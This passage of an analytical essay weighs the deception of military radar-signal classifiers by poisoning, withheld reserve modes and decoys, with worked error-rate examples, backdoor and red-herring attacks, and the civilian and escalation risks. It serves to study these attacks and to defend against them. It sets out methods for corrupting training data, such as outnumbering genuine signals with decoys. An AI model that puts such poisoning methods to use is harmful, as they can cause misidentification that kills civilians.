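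Both treaties concentrated on hidden data rather than invented data. START I made forgery harder because a listener could compare the recordings with its own interceptions and with radar observations of the missile's flight. A similar arrangement for radar libraries seems unlikely. The two countries gave up some secrecy about missiles because each needed to verify the other's compliance. No treaty limits radar modes, so countries would gain nothing comparable by revealing theirs.

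### Civilians in the path of a misidentification

The most serious objection to poisoning is that a weapon that misidentifies its targets may kill civilians. Suppose a coast has 200 civilian radars and 5 missile radars. False data causes an enemy's classifier to label 5 per cent of the civilian radars as missile radars, while it still identifies all the real ones. It reports 15 missile radars, of which 10 are civilian. If an air force attacked every site on that list, two-thirds of its targets would be civilian.

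Conti replies that planners should design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. An agent with access to the training data might manage this, but someone who can only send signals and has no control over the labels is much less likely to. Conti also recommends saying that corrupted data may make a misidentification statistically more likely, not that it will "ensure" one. That wording is more honest, but it makes the promise of precise targeting harder to believe.

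Conti worries that an enemy whose corrupted system kills civilians will blame the United States. He treats this largely as a problem of public perception, to be managed with careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns. But the accusation could be partly correct under Kwik's test.

A supporter of poisoning could answer that some false data keeps weapons from firing. The patrol boats, for example, would make an enemy less likely to shoot at ships. But this protection lasts only until the enemy discovers the trick, after which the enemy might suspect that any navigation radar belongs to a missile ship, even one on a fishing boat or ferry.

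### False data that spreads

Poisoned data can also reach people the poisoner wanted to protect. Hershkovitz explains that armed forces and intelligence agencies adapt public AI models and reuse shared datasets, so one corrupted source can affect many systems. Conti concedes that the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. An American operation that poisoned a public dataset to mislead China could therefore corrupt American systems too.

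Radio signals are even harder to confine. Both a navy's allies and its enemies would record the patrol boats' signals, and an allied frigate might fail to recognise a friendly missile ship. Conversely, making harmless boats look like missile boats could lead an ally to fire on them. The navy can warn its allies, but each government it warns could leak the secret. If it warns only a few senior officers, it repeats the British mistake with Operation Fuller.

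The navy can at least keep correct records of its own transmissions, which protects its library as long as the people who maintain it know about the deception. An agent who alters a single private dataset avoids most of the problem, unless the opponent shares or sells the data.

### When a warning system is wrong

Conti presents poisoning as a way to shape a future battlefield without "overt escalation". He also lists enemy misfires and overcorrections among its benefits. In a crisis, an enemy that overcorrects might shoot at an aircraft that was no threat, which could start the fighting the operation was supposed to avoid.

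False data can cause a false alarm if it makes a harmless radar look hostile. Making a hostile radar look harmless may keep a crisis calm for a while, but it can also encourage an opponent to take risks it would have avoided with better information.

One possible safeguard is to corrupt only the systems that choose targets on the battlefield and not those that warn of attack. This is difficult with radar data because the same records can serve both purposes, as they did in the US Air Force's 1994 database. If an opponent's database works similarly, the sender of a false signal cannot control which uses it will affect.

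An opponent who found corrupted data during a crisis could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming, and would not know how much of its other data was false. Conti compares poisoning to "preparation of the environment", the military term for secret work that makes later operations easier. Conti and Hershkovitz both expect loss of trust to slow decisions as commanders go back to human judgement, which might give diplomats more time. But a government that feared its warning system would fail could also decide to strike early, and neither of them offers evidence about which reaction is more likely.

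A withheld mode is less dangerous in this respect because it puts no false threat into anyone's records. But if its owner switches it on during a crisis, an opponent that sees an unknown signal from a familiar missile battery may take it as a sign that war is about to begin.

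## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody has documented a case, from the Channel Dash to the war in Ukraine, in which a false radar signal entered an opponent's library and later misled anyone in battle. Listeners did make mistakes, but the signals involved were missing, new or genuine. False training examples appear only in the simulated attacks and the proposals for covert action.

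| Case | What the owner showed or hid | False examples in the data? | Who applied the label | How the opponent could find out | How long it lasted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming before the Channel Dash, 1942 | Showed growing interference | No, the noise was real | British radar operators | Radar on another frequency; older logs | An hour or two on the day | Good for the jamming, weaker for a planned build-up |
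| Cold War reserve modes | Hid real modes | None known | Nobody, as there was no recording | Defectors, components, captured sets, leaks during tests | Until first use or a leak | Good for the policy, poor for any single mode |
| SA-6 in 1973 | A new system, with no proven reserve mode | None known | Israeli analysts | Photographs of the vehicles | Worst in the first two days | Good for the losses, none for a withheld mode |
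| Stealth aircraft with reflectors | Showed a stronger echo, hid the true one | No, but the echoes were untypical of war | The opponent, usually correctly | Photographs; flights without reflectors; long-wave radar | Since at least 1995 | Good for the reflectors, weaker for the motive |
| SA-20 and the F-35, 2022 | May have hidden a real mode | None known | US personnel | Other intelligence on the site | Until the data update, date unknown | One officer's account |
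| Transmitter against a learning jammer | Showed deliberate errors, including silences | Yes, as a guide to normal behaviour | The jammer, by a fixed rule | More errors in its own tests | As long as the errors continued | Simulation |
| Backdoors in signal classifiers | Hid a trigger in the examples | Usually | The attacker | Checks on the network, which sometimes fail | Until someone retrains on clean data | Simulation |
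| Covert poisoning of military data | Would add false data | Yes | An agent with access | Data checks; monitoring of the model | Unknown | Proposal only |

In the field cases, any labels came from the listeners. The attacker writes the labels only in the backdoor experiments and in the plan that Conti published through the Lieber Institute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) illustrates clean-label poisoning with a case close to ELINT in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. People who write malware can submit files to services that collect it, and antivirus programs then label the files. A radar's owner similarly controls the signals but not their labels, although an intelligence analyst is harder to predict than an antivirus program.

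Listeners could usually best detect the deception by checking a source that the deceiver did not control, such as a radar on another frequency or a photograph of the reflectors. The jammer that Sagduyu and colleagues simulated had no such source, but it received the right answer at the end of every time slot, so it could have detected a problem by counting its growing errors. A listener gets no such warning about a mode that is used only in war.

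Most of the evidence comes from one side. American documents show that owners meant to keep modes and signatures secret, but not what any opponent's library contained as a result. Andrle's account of the SA-20 shows a failed identification, but not what the Russians intended. The Channel Dash is the only case for which historians have evidence about both sides. Byford calls the dash a tactical success for Germany but ultimately a strategic failure, so a successful deception can bring little strategic benefit.

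### Two radars and one boundary

An invented example shows how these differences affect a classifier. Suppose a listener has recorded threat radar A, which averages 1,000 pulses a second, and harmless radar B, which averages 1,400. The rates vary around those averages in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 50, and the listener has equal numbers of examples. The classifier uses only the pulse rate and assigns each signal to the radar with the nearer average, so the boundary lies halfway between them:

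(1,000 + 1,400) / 2 = 1,200

This is four standard deviations from each average, so the classifier makes only about one mistake in 30,000 signals. In war, the owner switches A to a reserve mode that averages 1,350, with the same spread. A's average is now on the wrong side of the boundary, by

(1,350 − 1,200) / 50 = 3 standard deviations

and the classifier labels 99.87 per cent of A's signals as B. Every training example was genuine and had the right label.

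The listener can add a rule that labels a signal "unknown" when it is more than 150 from both averages. The classifier then labels a signal B only if it falls between 1,250 and 1,550. If the reserve mode averages 1,800, practically all of its signals are labelled "unknown". If it averages 1,350, the classifier still labels 97.7 per cent of them B.

The rule flags nearly all of the remaining 2.3 per cent and only about 0.3 per cent of ordinary signals. That might be enough for an analyst with time to examine the flagged signals, but a crew flying towards the missile battery would not have that time.

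### The same trick under two labels

Now suppose the owner tries to mislead the listener in peacetime. In 30 per cent of A's recorded signals, the radar imitates B at 1,400. The listener knows from photographs that these signals come from A's missile battery, and labels them A. A's average becomes

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1,400 = 1,120

and the boundary moves to 1,260. Without the "unknown" rule, the classifier now misses 96.4 per cent of the signals from the 1,350 mode instead of 99.87 per cent, so the ruse slightly helps the listener. It also tells analysts that A can operate at 1,400, which is probably worth more to them than the change in the boundary.

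Because of the ruse, the classifier now mistakes 0.26 per cent of B's signals for the threat, up from 0.003 per cent. If the listener also uses the "unknown" rule, the rule flags 27 per cent of A's ordinary signals as unknown, because it measures distance from 1,120, a rate that A hardly ever uses. An engineer could fix this by storing two averages for A, but would first have to notice that A's examples fall into two groups.

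The result changes if the listener attributes signals to the wrong source. Suppose 30 per cent of the examples labelled B are decoys that copy A's ordinary rate of 1,000, as the patrol boats imitate a guidance radar. B's average falls to 1,280 and the boundary to 1,140. The classifier then misses 0.26 per cent of A's ordinary signals, or about one in 400, up from 0.003 per cent. This small error rate fits NIST's observation that wrong labels may have to make up a large share of the data to degrade a whole model.

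Withholding the 1,350 mode hid almost every signal and needed no decoys, but it protects A only in that mode, and only until the listener records and identifies it. The decoys have a much weaker effect, but they work on the signal A uses every day.

Other classifiers would respond differently to the same decoys. The table gives the share of A's ordinary signals that each of four simple designs would miss, given plenty of examples.

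| How the classifier decides | Ordinary A signals it misses |
|---|---|
| Nearer average | 0.26% |
| Average and spread of each class | 3.2% |
| Label of the single most similar recording | 23% |
| Majority label among many similar recordings | 0.003% |

A classifier that allows for spread does worse because the decoys make B look very variable, so it accepts signals far from B's average. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar recording is wrong 3 times in 13, because there are three decoys near 1,000 for every ten genuine recordings of A. If it takes a vote among many similar recordings instead, the genuine ones outnumber the decoys, which then have no effect. Even without decoys, all four designs would miss the withheld mode about 99.9 per cent of the time, since nearly all the recordings around 1,350 are of B. A large neural network with many input features is harder to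 predict, so engineers would have to test it.

The owner can make decoys much more effective by withholding A's genuine signals. 300 decoys are outvoted when the listener has 1,000 genuine recordings of A. But if A has transmitted so rarely that the listener has only 200, the decoys are the majority, and the classifier labels practically all of A's ordinary signals as B.

### Attribution and resemblance

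If the listener traces an imitation to its real source, the imitation does little harm and may reveal one of the sender's capabilities. To trace it, the listener needs evidence about the sender other than the pulse pattern, such as its location, photographs or the hardware fingerprints that White and colleagues measured.

Resemblance to a harmless radar matters separately from secrecy. The owner withheld both modes equally, but a simple "unknown" rule catches only the 1,800 mode. In the terms US doctrine (*JP 3-85*) uses for reserve modes, the 1,800 mode would be "unknown" to a listener with this rule and the 1,350 mode would be "misunderstood", even though the owner had sent nothing misleading.

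Full disclosure would reduce the errors at 1,350 but not eliminate them. Suppose the listener obtained thousands of correctly labelled recordings of that mode and gave it its own average. The boundary with B would be at 1,375, only half a standard deviation from either average, so the classifier would still miss 31 per cent of the mode's signals and mistake 31 per cent of B's signals for the threat. Secrecy accounts for the increase in missed signals from 31 to 99.87 per cent. The other 31 per cent would be missed because the mode's pulse rate is so close to B's, and more recordings of the pulse rate would not change that.

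An owner choosing a reserve mode therefore has a good reason to place it close to a common civil radar. A listener can prepare by listing the harmless radars that a threat radar's hardware could imitate and looking for another feature that distinguishes them from the threat radar. Moving the boundary alone would cause many false alarms. To catch half of the signals from the 1,350 mode, the listener would have to set the boundary at 1,350 and report 16 per cent of B's signals as threats.

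### Whether withholding is poisoning

One event can be both poisoning and distribution shift. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines poisoning as "inserting, editing, or removing points" to move a model's decision boundaries, and adds that such changes can create a mismatch between the training data and the data the model later receives. The dispute is over whether keeping a radar silent counts as removing points.

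The argument that it does starts from the result. If a saboteur broke into the listener's archive and deleted every recording of the 1,350 mode, most people would call that poisoning. An owner who never transmits the mode leaves the listener with the same data. More generally, the share of a signal x in the listener's recordings is proportional to

p(x) × q(x)

where p(x) is how often the radar would send x if its owner had no secrets, and q(x) is the chance that the owner lets a listener record it. The owner of a reserve mode sets q to zero for that mode. By choosing q for every other mode as well, the owner can shape the training data without sending a single false pulse.

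Researchers have used the word this way. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, studied an adversary who only hides data, and they used the phrase "to poison" in their subtitle. They extended the attack to more kinds of model in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2026). The adversary supplies data with selected entries left blank, and the victim either discards the incomplete records or fills the blanks, for instance with averages. They found that modest omissions could do serious harm. In one small example, they hid one of two measurements in 8.4 per cent of the records. That measurement appeared almost irrelevant in the resulting model, although the model's accuracy fell by only 0.4 per cent. In a real data set about twins, their omissions changed an estimated treatment effect from −1.61 per cent to as high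 as 10 per cent.

However, the 2026 paper also supports the opposing view. It describes these attacks as significantly different from earlier data poisoning because the adversary neither inserts nor alters anything. Hershkovitz similarly defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, and Conti writes of introducing corrupted data.

Keeping a radar mode off the air is even further from ordinary poisoning than those experiments are. Koyuncu's adversary supplies a table with visible blanks and exploits how the victim handles them, but someone recording radar signals cannot see that anything is missing. The radar's owner has not deleted anything either, because a mode that has never been transmitted leaves no recordings. The classifier learns nothing false about peacetime signals, but it goes wrong by applying what it learned to wartime ones.

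Secrecy is also more likely to deceive a listener who doesn't expect anything to be missing. *Deception through Half-Truths* (2020) studies a decision-maker who sees only the facts that an adversary has left unmasked and makes no allowance for the masking. The US Air Force's analysts did allow for hidden signals, since they had orders to predict foreign reserve modes. A classifier trained in the ordinary way makes no such allowance, so an air force that replaces its analysts' judgement with such a classifier could be deceived by secrecy that the analysts would have taken into account.

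#### True examples that teach the wrong thing

There is a stronger case for calling reflectors and restricted peacetime settings poisoning, because the owner does put something into the data. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes a close parallel in computer security. Its attacks target software that learns to recognise a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, by collecting samples and noting which strings of bytes appear in all of them. In a "red herring" attack, every sample is a real copy of the worm and is correctly labelled, but the worm's author has added strings that the worm does not need. The software includes these strings in its description, so later copies of the worm can escape detection by leaving them out.

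In one version, the author creates α needless strings and puts each of them into a given copy with probability p. After learning from s copies, the software can be expected to miss this share of new ones:

1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the formula gives 85 per cent after 10 samples, 52 per cent after 200 and about 1 per cent after 1,000. The delay matters because a worm spreads while the software is learning. Newsome and colleagues calculated that a worm the software could have stopped at 0.5 per cent of vulnerable computers could instead reach 33 per cent.

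The software eventually recovers because the strings appear at random, so a large sample shows that they are optional. When an air force keeps reflectors on almost every peacetime flight and removes them in war, even thousands of peacetime recordings would not show its opponent that the reflectors are optional, although a photograph of an aircraft without them might. Peacetime recordings would also not show that the restricted settings Wiley describes in the textbook extract on GlobalSpec are optional.

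It seems fair to call misleading peacetime signals clean-label poisoning if the radar's owner intends them to teach an opponent the wrong signature. A reserve mode that is not transmitted in peacetime is better described as "engineered distribution shift". This term makes clear that an adversary planned the change, and it reserves "poisoning" for cases where the data contain something a defender could find and remove.

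### What each answer means for defence

A defender who treats withholding as poisoning is likely to start by cleaning the data. NIST lists several methods, including filters that remove outliers and a procedure that excludes any example that makes the model less accurate. None of these methods can supply the missing recordings of a withheld signal.

Outlier filters could also destroy useful evidence. Suppose one signal from the 1,350 mode leaks during a test, and the listener correctly labels it A. The signal lies seven standard deviations from A's average, so an outlier filter would delete the only evidence of the mode. It would be safer to keep the recording out of the training set but store it for an analyst and look for a second signal like it.

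Checking where data came from has a similar limit. Hershkovitz recommends that agencies know the origin of their data, how it entered the system and how much confidence it deserves. That is sensible advice against decoys, but Koyuncu and colleagues point out that omission can still work when every record is cryptographically signed, because the adversary does not change any record. They say no defence against their attacks exists yet.

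Thinking of withholding as poisoning has one advantage, because it makes engineers ask who chose the data. If they think of distribution shift as an accident, they may test the classifier only against random changes. Suppose they let A's wartime average fall anywhere between 500 and 2,000, with every value equally likely. The classifier with the "unknown" rule would label only about 20 per cent of A's signals as B, and the engineers might find that tolerable. A's owner could raise the figure to 97.7 per cent by choosing 1,350. Engineers should therefore test the classifier against the worst mode that the hardware allows.

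A defender who treats the problem as distribution shift will put more effort into predicting modes, examining captured equipment, flagging unknown signals and updating libraries quickly. These measures are better suited to missing data than to false data, and some could help an opponent who sends false signals. Faster updates could help such an opponent, as could a readiness to accept unusual signals as new modes of a known radar, because the defender would then accept decoys too.

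One way to counter withholding without admitting more false signals is to record which signals a radar could produce but nobody has observed. If A's hardware can produce any rate from 500 to 2,000 but listeners have recorded it only between 850 and 1,150, they have observed a fifth of its range. Engineers could use this record to decide where to test the classifier and which harmless radars to compare with A, though it would not show which rate the owner will use in war.
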